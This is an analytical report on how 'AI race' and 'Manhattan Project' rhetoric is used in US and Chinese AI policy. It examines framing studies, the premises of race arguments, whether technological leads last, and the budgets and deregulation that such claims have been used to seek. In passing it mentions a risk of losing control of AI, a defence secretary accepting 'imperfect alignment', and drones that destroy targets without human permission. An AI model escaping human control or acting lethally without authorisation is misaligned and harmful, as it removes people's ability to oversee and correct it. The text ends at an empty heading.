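# "AI race" and "Manhattan Project" language in AI policy: who uses it, what it is used for, and how to judge it

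## What the race and Manhattan Project language means

The "AI race" is the idea that countries, above all the United States and China, are competing to develop artificial intelligence (AI) and that one of them will win. Politicians, officials and company executives use the phrase in speeches, bills and reports. Some go further and call for a new Manhattan Project. The original was the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb between 1942 and 1946, and in AI policy the name has become shorthand for a large state-led effort. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that a narrative has taken hold in the United States that the race is already under way. One of its examples is a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI),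 meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

A current example is the home page of SI.gov, a US government website. The page, titled *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, opens with "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." The reason given further down is that whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem" will set global standards and collect the economic and security rewards.

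Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. The website's phrase is much broader. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The same home page advertises "SI literacy" for schoolchildren. A sentence that seems to be about one extraordinary future technology may therefore be about AI in general.

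### Frames

A frame is a way of describing an issue that makes some facts and remedies more prominent than others. Describing AI development as a race emphasizes speed and relative position, such as who leads, by how many months, and what might slow the leader down. People then pay less attention to whether the technology works reliably or who gains from it at home, even though nobody has denied that these things matter. The word "frame" doesn't imply that a description is false, and race framing can rest on entirely true statements.

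The effect is easiest to see when people use competing frames to describe the same facts. China's government presents AI as the collective property of humanity and the United States as a power that restricts access to it. Within that frame, according to HSToday's *Beijing’s Campaign to Define the AI Age*, American export controls (government limits on selling goods or technology abroad, here mainly advanced chips) count as evidence of exclusion, and Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, count as a public good. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes the release of such models as a deliberate strategy to expand global dependence on China. Both descriptions could be partly right.

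People on every side of AI policy choose their frames, and some test them first. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (FrameWorks Institute, 2026) tested candidate frames on members of the public in 50 short interviews in December 2022 and 50 more in August 2024. The frames were intended for groups working to advance AI "for the public interest".

Some communication scholars think the concept of a frame is hard to define. *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse*, a 2026 article in the International Journal of Communication, cites Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar's complaint that definitions based on what stands out, like the one above, are "too loose to have practical value". The article also gives four older criteria from Cappella and Jamieson. A frame must have identifiable ideas and wording, appear commonly in journalism, be easy to tell from other frames, and be recognisable to people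 other than the researcher. Race framing does well on wording and frequency. It is less easy to tell from other frames, because talk of a race between countries overlaps with ordinary talk of business competition. This has caused problems for everyone who has tried to count it.

### Arms races, security dilemmas and securitisation

In international relations, an arms race means rival states building up weapons in response to each other. Politicians use the term more loosely. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". Taken literally, "artificial intelligence" includes AI used in office software as well as in missile guidance.

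Scholars tend to reject describing AI competition as a whole as an arms race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It found broad agreement that the description is wrong because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a specific weapon. It also found agreement that the wider competition could contain an arms race in military applications. The review is not a poll of the field, since it covers writers who already find the nuclear comparison worth studying. There are also dissenters, such as Crispin Rovere, who argued in *The National Interest* in 2020 that the AI race is an arms race. Under the distinction between military AI and AI as a whole, evidence that two armies are buying autonomous drones supports a claim about military AI but does little to show that a country is in an arms race over chatbots.

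A security dilemma arises when one state's defensive steps look like a threat to another, which then responds in kind, even if neither wants a conflict. Rendall and colleagues think AI could produce an unusually severe case. Some writers expect the first country to reach superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give it lasting dominance over all rivals. A state that believes this can hardly ignore a rival's progress. It will also struggle to measure that progress, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and tests of its abilities are imprecise. But Rendall and colleagues concede that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. If they do, the fear that drives the dilemma would be weaker.

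Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, whether or not it is one, so that exceptional measures seem justified. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a near-textbook example in September 2026, when he told a Breitbart event that if China were to pull away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Anyone who accepts this can dismiss objections about electricity bills or local consent without answering them.

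The most thorough treatment of securitisation in this debate is He and Heeks's *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, which reviews 62 publications that appeared by 2024, together with major policy documents. It focuses on a related phrase, "AI cold war", which it traces to an October 2018 article in *Wired*. He and Heeks argue that "AI arms race" and "AI cold war", unlike plainer terms such as "AI race", securitise, meaning that they cast the other state as a danger that calls for exceptional measures. "Cold war" also militarises, by describing relations through military ideas and imagery.

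He and Heeks take the case for such language seriously. Most AI has both civilian and military uses. It spreads through daily life and across borders more easily than missiles do, and its future uses are unclear. States and defence contractors are also investing heavily in military applications.

The critics in their review make three main complaints. The first is that the language exaggerates. During the first Cold War, American officials based policy on a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and both later proved fictional. The second is that the language serves large technology companies, which want lighter regulation and more public money. The third is that it may do harm. American and Chinese rhetoric may escalate in response to each other, research collaboration and safety work may suffer, and other countries may have to choose sides. Some critics add that the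 field is poorly described as a contest between two powers, since the European Union roughly matches China on company patents.

Critics disagree about the motives of people who use this language. Some suspect deliberate exaggeration, while others think the speakers at least partly believe what they say. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true, and a speaker can be sincere, self-interested and correct at once. The number of critics in He and Heeks's review is weak evidence about expert opinion as a whole, because they searched for the phrase "AI cold war", and a search like that will pick up many writers who set out to examine the phrase critically. Much of this literature also predates DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model of early 2025 that, as He and Heeks note, reopened the argument over whether China could catch up.

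### Policy analysis and advocacy

Policy analysis compares options on stated criteria and could reach a different conclusion if the evidence changed, while advocacy assembles reasons for a conclusion already chosen. The two differ in how the writer reached the conclusion, but readers see only the finished text. They have to check whether the writer considered alternatives, presented contrary evidence, and indicated what would change the recommendation.

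Many texts both advocate a policy and contain analysis that readers can use without accepting that policy. Rendall and colleagues, for example, argue against racing throughout, and they want the United States to put AI safety first and avoid provoking a race. They also give reasons to doubt that fear of superintelligence would lead states into preventive war, and they report political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligent opponent.

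A firm conclusion does not prove advocacy either. Gibbons (2026) states in the subtitle of *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. She may have reached that conclusion through careful comparison, and readers can tell only by examining her argument.

A text written to advocate a position can still be correct. Anti-smoking campaigners had made up their minds long before they wrote their leaflets, and they were right about the danger. Knowing that a text is advocacy gives readers a reason to check what it omits, but not to reject its conclusion.

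### How common the race frame is

*Mainframes* (August 2020), by Andrew Imbrie and three colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was an early attempt to measure the use of this frame. They searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 by the news agency Reuters, the defence news site *Defense One* and the journal *Foreign Affairs*. They counted uses of a single frame, "AI competition", which covers any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, including "arms race", "Sputnik Moment" and "battle for talent". They then sorted each use by its purpose: motivation, where the writer wants something to change; explanation, where the writer describes how things stand; or critique, where the writer questions the race frame.

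The number of articles using the frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most uses were explanatory. Motivation, the category nearest to advocacy, was more common in *Defense One*, which mixes news with opinion, than in Reuters. The Americans who most often used the frame to motivate came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. Abroad, the French and Russian governments used it this way most often.

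In *RheFrameDetect*, Ghosh and Loustaunau (2021) used articles supplied by CSET to train software to detect the frame. Human coders found it in 249 of 3,496 Reuters articles on AI, 43 of 537 in *Defense One* and 1 of 55 in *Foreign Affairs*, or about 7 per cent overall. Two coders independently read a tenth of the documents and agreed 97 per cent of the time on whether an article contained the frame. That rate somewhat overstates how reliable the coding was, because the great majority of articles did not contain the frame and were easy to agree on. The definition was also broad enough to include a sentence about the Chinese company iFlyTek beating Facebook in speech-processing contests, so the share of articles about a race between countries must be lower than 7 per cent.

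In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) made the first real comparison of rival frames. They searched the LexisNexis news database for 2012 to 2020 and found 125,567 articles that mentioned AI, of which 3,207 (2.6 per cent) used at least one of four frames.

| Frame | AI as | Articles, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Peak year by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | a race between countries or companies | 1,702 | 1.3% | 2015 |
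| World Without Work | a replacement for human labour | 688 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic Gold Rush | a source of massive wealth | 670 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer Robots | weapons that choose their own targets | 480 | 0.2% | 2015 |

Competition was clearly the most common frame, but the percentages are low in large part because of the search method. The search looked for set phrases within 20 characters of a mention of AI, so it would miss a race described in other words. When Imbrie and colleagues checked a sample of 250 articles, they found six that the search had wrongly passed over. Applied to the roughly 122,000 articles without a detected frame, that rate implies some 2,900 misses, nearly as many as the search found. Hand coding also suggests that the search undercounted. Ghosh and Loustaunau report that coders found the competition frame in 649 of 9,984 LexisNexis articles, or 6.5 per cent,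 although the two sets of articles may differ in other respects.

More than a fifth of the competition articles came from PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, and the database did not include *The Wall Street Journal* or *The Washington Post*. The most important limitation is that both CSET studies counted news coverage, so they provide little evidence about the speeches, bills and official reports in which people ask for policies.

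Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, examined 300,000 words from political leaders, civil servants, industry, advocates, academics and the public in the EU, the UK and the US. He found four dominant frames: Journey-Race, Journey, War and Building. Industry speakers used Journey-Race very consistently, while advocates and academics used many different frames. His categories differ from CSET's, so comparing the studies cannot show whether race language has become more common since 2020.

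### Chronology, 2017 to 2026

- July 2017: China's State Council publishes a national AI plan that aims for world leadership by 2030.
- October 2018: *Wired* publishes "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All".
- March 2021: The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, issues its final report.
- October 2022: The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
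- November 2024: The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission calls for a Manhattan Project-like programme for AGI.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model.
- 23 July 2025: Trump signs orders on data-centre permits and on exports of American AI technology.
- 24 November 2025: Trump launches the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in science.
- July 2026: Federal agencies commit over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*.
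- 13 September 2026: Trump answers AI executives' calls for a slowdown with "whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*.
- 29 September 2026: Trump orders the change of term from "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence".
- 4 October 2026: Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, as Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.
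- 18 November 2026: The U.S.-China commission sends Congress 30 recommendations, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).
- 20 November 2026: The House Homeland Security Committee publishes the joint report on Chinese open-weight models and calls for an American alternative.

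## Stating the race claim so that it can be checked

Nobody can check the claim "we are in a race with China" without knowing what the two countries are racing to do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that a race needs a clearly defined goal. Countries compete over economic growth, but "there is no GDP race", since no level of output would end the competition. A reader can start by asking who is racing, what would count as winning, what the winner gets and how long the winner keeps it. People use "the AI race" for at least four contests, and the answers differ for each.

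### Four contests that share a name

| Contest | Runners | Finish line | Prize | How long the prize lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Armed forces and their suppliers | None | Faster, cheaper or more accurate operations | Until the other side copies or counters it |
| First arrival at AGI | The United States and China in most speeches; a few companies in practice | An AI system that gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage | Dominance over all rivals | Permanently, if such an advantage is possible |
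| Market share and technical standards | Companies, with governments behind them | None, unless someone sets a target | Revenue, and influence over the rules others adopt | As long as customers find it costly to switch |
| Rivalry between companies | Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models | The next leading model | Customers, investors and staff | Often only months |

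Armed forces already gain from AI. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) reports a test in which 20 people using the American targeting system Maven matched a cell of 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. But an army gets this kind of advantage only if it buys the software and learns to use it. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (Kahl and Mitre) notes that American security agencies buy slowly and lack early access to the newest models. A country could therefore have the best models and still fall behind in military AI.

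The race to AGI has the largest prize and rests on the most assumptions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the argument for racing: AGI is feasible soon; it would give a decisive strategic advantage to whoever controls it while competitors do not; a nation's security depends on who controls it; and some rival is racing or likely to race.

At least one official has defined what winning the market contest would mean. Kahl and Mitre quote David Sacks, speaking as White House AI adviser, defining victory as 80 per cent of the world using the American "tech stack", meaning the chips, data centres, models and software that AI services run on. Anyone could check whether that target had been met, but it is less clear why 80 per cent should count as winning and 60 per cent should not, or what would stop the share from falling the following year.

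Rivalry between companies is easy to mistake for rivalry between countries. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an assessment that the existing AGI race is mainly between companies based in the United States. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) also distinguishes a race among a handful of companies from one between two superpowers. If a rule slows one American developer and an American competitor overtakes it, that is a loss for the first company but not necessarily for the United States.

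Other writers count the races differently. Kahl and Mitre list five, including a "race to the bottom" on safety that both countries should want to avoid. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper in which the AI developer urges the United States to stay ahead of China, lists four fronts: model capability, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability while the economy changes. Späth counts two contests. He thinks arriving first matters between the United States and China, while other states can manage with models that are good enough. He also describes a "rubber-band" pattern in which open models close most of the gap within months, which fits poorly with the idea that arriving first decides the contest between the two leaders. Readers don't need to settle on one list, as long as they can tell which contest an author means at each step.

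### The argument in five premises

The race claim becomes an argument when someone uses it to support a policy. Written out in full, the argument usually has this form:

1. There is a contest.
2. The rival is running in it.
3. Coming first brings a lasting prize.
4. The proposed policy makes our side faster.
5. The policy costs less than the prize is worth.

The race argument supports the policy only if all five premises are true and about the same contest. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent. If the race argument fails, there might still be other reasons for the policy. For example, faster permits for power lines could be a good idea even in a country with no rivals.

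Evidence about the rival has to come from what the rival spends, builds and says, not from American fears. Evidence about speed has to compare both sides, since a policy that helps them equally doesn't change the gap. It also has to show that the time gained is meaningful. Removing safety rules gains very little unless they delay developers enough to matter, a condition that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls the "low drag" assumption.

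Arguments most often go wrong in comparing a policy's drawbacks with the prize, because a single policy rarely decides a whole contest. Suppose a policy raises the chance of winning by *p*, the prize is worth *V* and the policy's drawbacks add up to *C*. The policy is worth adopting only if *p* × *V* is greater than *C*. If the prize is a few more months of higher sales, *p* has to be substantial. But even a tiny *p* seems to justify almost any drawbacks when the prize is world domination, which helps explain why the AGI contest is so useful to advocates.

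The downsides of going fast can also include a chance of disaster. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials afraid of losing the race might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more of losing control of AI. Katja Grace argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish competitor. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has openly stated the opposite premise. When he ordered the military to adopt AI, he said it must accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully share its users' aims. He was talking about military AI, so his judgement doesn't carry over to a law on chatbots.

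### The opening of the AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." This sentence names only one competitor, and "global dominance" could refer to any of the contests in the table except the one between companies.

The next sentence narrows the claim to an argument that now also appears on SI.gov: whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. This is the market contest with a military benefit added, but the text doesn't explain how winning the market would lead to that benefit.

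The introduction refers only to "competitors", although the plan later names China. It doesn't say how long the prize would last, but its comparison to the space race suggests a moment of final victory. It is more explicit about speed, calling for the removal of "unnecessary regulatory barriers" that hinder companies, but it doesn't estimate how much time this would save. Calling the barriers "unnecessary" assumes that little would be lost by removing them. The introduction promises vigilance about misuse and new risks but doesn't weigh those risks against the expected gain in speed.

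These gaps don't make the claim false. Politicians rarely state every premise of an argument, and the fair response is to supply the missing ones in their strongest form. The completed argument might run as follows. The United States and China are competing to have the largest AI industry, and China is trying to overtake the United States. The country with the largest industry will set standards that last for decades. Removing certain rules will make the American industry grow faster relative to China's, and the gain will outweigh the harm.

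Colin Kahl's *Foreign Affairs* article *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) estimates that American firms control about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute (the chips and computing capacity used to train and run models) and Chinese firms about 10 per cent. If the amount of compute decides the race, the United States was already well ahead, and the argument for the policy also needs a reason, missing from the original sentence, to think that the lead is in danger without it.

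### Is there a finish line?

The American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue against the race claim in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They say the space race had an obvious end, when someone planted a flag on the Moon, but AI has none. In military AI, for example, countries keep adding capabilities. In their view, a country could win such a contest for good only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research and monitoring it forever after, or threatening it with annihilation. They write that if officials mean this kind of victory, they should tell the public.

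Even some who want the United States to stay ahead agree about the finish line. Anthropic accepts that the word "race" can wrongly suggest one, and prefers to describe "an ongoing contest for advantage". (The company goes on to use "race" several times in the same paper.)

This objection counts against the claim that the United States can win once and then relax. It counts much less against the claim that the country should stay ahead, because a continuing contest can reward the leader every year. Britain's naval rivalry with other European powers before the First World War had no finish line either, and its admirals still had good reason to care who had more battleships. But without a finish line, there is no single decisive moment that would justify suspending ordinary rules until it has passed.

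The AGI contest is a special case because a decisive strategic advantage would be a finish line, if anyone could reach it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that arriving first would be enough. In their example, AI progress comes in numbered levels, and a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Dominance would then depend on the size of the lead, so a country that won narrowly would not gain it.

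Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also use a simple game to show how much depends on this point. Each of two countries either races or holds back. On the pro-racing view, a country that races alone gets 4 points, mutual restraint gives each country 3, a mutual race gives each 2, and a country that holds back alone gets 0. A country then scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and of racing alone to 3 because lasting dominance is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

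Their numbers support only a limited version of that conclusion. In the revised game, a country still never does worse by racing than by holding back, and it does better by racing if its rival races (1 point instead of 0). The case for restraint also depends on their argument that racing makes the rival more likely to race and that cooperation or deterrence can make the rival less likely to do so.

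### How leads leak away

Arbel and Tokson's other main argument is that a lead in AI doesn't last, because competitors learn from the leader. They give examples of several ways this happens.

Publication is the most open one. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and described it in a 2017 paper. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Companies also release models for anyone to download. The Chinese company DeepSeek built some versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama, and Meta in turn reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's methods.

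Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

Imitation requires even less access. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024. But competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson infer that a leader who speeds up may speed up its competitors too.

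Theft is another channel. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, experts generally place AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, on which only level 5 would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state.

Some measurements support the same conclusion. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025 on a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. The MMLU result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gap between two models closes once both score near the top of a test, even if one is still much better at harder work.

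The examples show that methods spread within months. They don't show that the follower catches up and stays level, since it could remain four months behind indefinitely. Companies can also slow the leakage if they stop publishing, improve their security and block suspicious accounts. Anthropic estimates that if the United States acted against distillation and closed gaps in its export controls, it might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. This is a forecast from a company that sells the models such a policy would protect, but Anthropic is right that policy can affect the rate of leakage, which weakens any argument that assumes the past rate will continue.

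### Could a lead compound or last?

The most important reply to the leakage argument is that a small lead could grow into a large one before anyone catches up, if each generation of models speeds up work on the next. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this may already be visible, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents. Anthropic adds that more compute lets a company run more experiments, which yield better methods, which make its compute more productive.

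Arbel and Tokson answer that a durable lead would require exponential growth, and that technologies usually run into diminishing returns. They expect chips, factories and electricity to become the bottleneck. They think America's competitors may have an advantage in supplying these, and point to China's lead in making solar panels. In their view, rivals would catch up soon after their own systems entered the same cycle.

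Measuring the lead in months can't settle the race claim, because the same lead can mean a small or large gap in capability. If AI capability, on some imaginary scale, doubles every year, a leader six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. We could therefore infer little about a period of very fast progress from evidence that Chinese developers were a few months behind during years of slower progress.

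The claim therefore depends on whether automated research will speed up progress that much. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, reports empirical support for rapid movement towards fully automated AI research, but less certainty about how far this would accelerate capabilities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a decisive advantage requires someone to remain in control of the AI, and that very fast, less cautious development makes losing control more likely.

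Another reply is that some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge this, citing stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. But they argue that these leads depend on factories, huge investment and manufacturing skills that nobody can learn from a document, whereas AI spreads through papers, online access to models and the hiring of researchers.

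This distinction is sound for methods, but frontier AI also needs chips, and making the best ones requires that same lithography. David Feith of the Hudson Institute estimates that Nvidia's leading AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Arbel and Tokson respond that o1 shifted competition towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate with fewer chips. Anthropic replies that finding better algorithms itself takes a lot of compute.

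The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Arbel and Tokson say that policymakers may be right to seek a sustainable lead through chip design, lithography, data centres and power generation. The claim that a lead will last is thus easier to defend for hardware than for models. An advocate who relies on the hardware lead lasting should therefore recommend policies that affect hardware, rather than relaxing the safety rules for chatbots, which does nothing to improve lithography.

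### Changing contests in mid-argument

The most common error in race arguments is to begin with one contest and finish with another. Here is an invented example: "China's army is buying AI weapons. Whoever reaches AGI first will dominate the world. So our states must stop regulating AI in hiring." The rival comes from the military contest, the prize from the AGI contest and the policy from the commercial one. Each sentence might be defensible, but the first two don't support the third, because no single contest has all five premises.

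Arbel and Tokson quote a technology lobbyist who said that the United States was in a race with China to lead the future of AI, and that a "fractured, state-by-state system" of rules would slow the country down. The lobbyist moved from a race between two countries to the burden of complying with different state laws, which falls on companies. Chuck Schumer, a senior Democratic senator, treated several contests as one when he said that if America fell behind on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere", and then listed the economy, the military, science and education. Kahl argues that an edge in one area does not automatically carry over to others, and expects each country to lead in some of them.

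The contests are linked, since revenue from customers can pay for training better models, and better models can help an army. But the strength of each link is a factual question on which informed people disagree. Anthropic expects a government that controls a new model to deploy the model's military capabilities within weeks. The slow purchasing that Kahl and Mitre describe suggests the Pentagon would take considerably longer.

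A simple way to catch the error is to replace every "AI race" in a text with the full name of the same contest, such as "the competition to sell AI services abroad". If a sentence then stops making sense or becomes plainly false, the author has probably changed contests.

The same check applies to arguments against the race claim. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, argues that creating AI tools is largely a business competition, but this doesn't establish how hard armies are competing over military AI. Arbel and Tokson take most of their examples of leakage from commercial models, which anyone can buy access to. They also apply the point to military competition, and predict that AI-based capabilities will spread even faster than advanced weapons did in the past. But a targeting system on a classified network has no public accounts that a rival could use to distil it.

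## What the race claim has been used to obtain

A race claim in a policy text usually comes with a request. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, calls this an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which quotes her, traces the practice to 2017. But the claim has failed several times, and in other cases officials had good reasons of their own to do what the speaker wanted.

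### Finding the request

A reader can find the request by crossing out every sentence about China, winning or falling behind. What remains is usually a request for money, a permit, the removal or blocking of a rule, or an order to move faster. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" in May 2025, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Without the reference to China, this is a request that Congress not regulate AI developers as the European Union does. A reader can then ask which rules he meant, who would gain if they didn't exist, and what Congress did.

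People use the race claim to ask for opposite things, so the request can't be inferred from the claim alone. Anthropic has invoked competition with China to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, and the chipmaker Nvidia has done so to argue for looser ones. Supporters of regulation use the claim too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that President Biden's farewell address combined a call for safeguards with the demand that America, not China, lead the world in AI.

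Even when a speaker makes the race claim and gets the policy, the claim may not have caused it. On his first day in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required companies to share safety test results with the government. A week later David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, wrote that DeepSeek's R1 model proved Trump right, because the order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". R1 made the decision easier to defend, but it can't have been the reason for it, because DeepSeek released the model the day Trump revoked the order, and the Republican platform had promised the repeal the previous summer.

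### Public money

Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while the defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI pressed it to spend more to counter China. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had also cited China in 2021 when it called for a fivefold increase. *Pentagon’s $1.8 billion AI request keeps US in ‘race to achieve superiority’* (Elkind, 2023) confirms the growth, reporting that the department asked for $874 million for fiscal year 2022, gave no figure for 2023 and asked for $1.8 billion for 2024. The article's most dramatic phrase, "the arms race of our generation", came from an outside expert, not the Pentagon.

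Growth then stopped for a year, with the 2025 request again at $1.8 billion, Defense News (2024) reported. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks told reporters that legal spending limits had constrained that year's budget, and she cited China's "rapid modernization" to argue for bigger defence budgets in later years, according to DefenseScoop (2024). In this case the spending cap outweighed the race claim. It is also unclear what the $1.8 billion covered. Officials could not immediately list the programmes in it, and the Pentagon's comptroller said a breakdown is hard to produce because AI is part of "so many things".

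The 2027 request is much larger, with $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, the networks that link forces on land, at sea, in the air and in space. Of this, $46 billion is for a multi-year effort to build a "sovereign AI arsenal", according to MeriTalk. A fairer comparison is with $3.2 billion in the 2025 request, which is the earlier $1.8 billion plus $1.4 billion for joint command and control. On that basis the increase is about eighteenfold, or about fourfold without the multi-year arsenal. Using the $1.8 billion alone exaggerates the increase to more than thirtyfold, because it leaves out the joint command and control money.

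A programme that begins with the race claim can still lose support. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field large numbers of cheap drones to counter China. Defense One (2026) reports that by 2025 the programme was struggling because members of Congress were criticising its slow progress and it had no permanent home or steady funding. The Pentagon dissolved it late that year and moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which received $225.9 million for 2026.

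For 2027 the administration asked for $54.6 billion for the same group. Only $1 billion of that was in the base budget, according to Breaking Defense (2026), so the rest depended on Congress approving additional money. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) expected close scrutiny because the increase appeared to be the largest in one year for any defence programme or office.

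The race claim can't be credited with all of these sums, because they are requests that Congress can cut and China is only one of the reasons for them. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) asks for $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" within a $350 billion package. The executive summary justifies the package by "decades of negligence" in areas such as munitions and doesn't mention China. The war in Ukraine has also given armies a reason to buy drones. Arbel and Tokson note that both sides there use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

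### Permits, power and local opposition

Transformer reports that OpenAI's 2025 comments on the planned AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and gave beating it as a reason to build data centres faster. The finished plan included fast-tracking for AI infrastructure, and in July 2025 Trump signed an order on data-centre permits. OpenAI got what it asked for, but the race argument may not have been the reason, because the administration was also cutting regulation in many industries where nobody talks of a race.

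Federal permits don't settle the objections of people who live near data centre sites. By spring 2026, some of the industry's allies were also invoking China in response to those objections, according to *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026). One theory was that Chinese propaganda was partly behind the opposition. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, wrote that Beijing was "trying to talk us into handcuffing ourselves", and cited an article about Chinese state media reports on data centres and rising energy costs.

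Experts told Capelouto that the theory was far-fetched. Samm Sacks said that Chinese state media tends to exploit existing divisions in the United States, and was probably doing so here. Even if Chinese outlets repeat a complaint about electricity prices, that doesn't affect whether the complaint is true, and residents can check it against their own bills.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution made a better argument for building. He told Congress that China is running "several different AI races" at once, and that the American response should include help with data-centre construction. This supports building more data centres nationally, but it is weak support for building on any particular site. If one town refuses a data centre, the developer can often build it elsewhere, and the United States loses some time but not the whole facility. The loss would be much greater if most towns refused,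 so the argument is more relevant to national or state policy than to a local zoning decision. It also doesn't settle who should pay for the extra power lines. When Capelouto wrote in May 2026, it was unclear how much support the propaganda theory would get in Washington.

### Speed in the armed forces

Officials can also use the race claim to justify their own orders. Arbel and Tokson report that when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to integrate AI into various systems, he said that military AI "is going to be a race" and that "therefore speed wins". He also said then that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. Hegseth had the authority to give the order without winning over Congress or a regulator, but the claim gave his department a reason to accept more risk.

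Hegseth's argument has some merit, because an army that waits for flawless software may lose to one whose software is good enough. But the risk of waiting and the risk of using flawed software both differ greatly from one system to another. A mistake in a program that schedules truck repairs leaves a truck idle, whereas a mistake in a targeting system can kill civilians or the army's own soldiers. In his statement, Hegseth gives one answer for all systems and estimates neither risk. Arbel and Tokson worry that under the pressure of a race, commanders will hand too many decisions to AI because it is faster than people.

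The Pentagon's notoriously slow purchasing system also gave it a reason to hurry that didn't depend on China. But it could speed up purchasing and still test carefully, whereas Hegseth's comparison suggests giving up some of the testing.

### State laws

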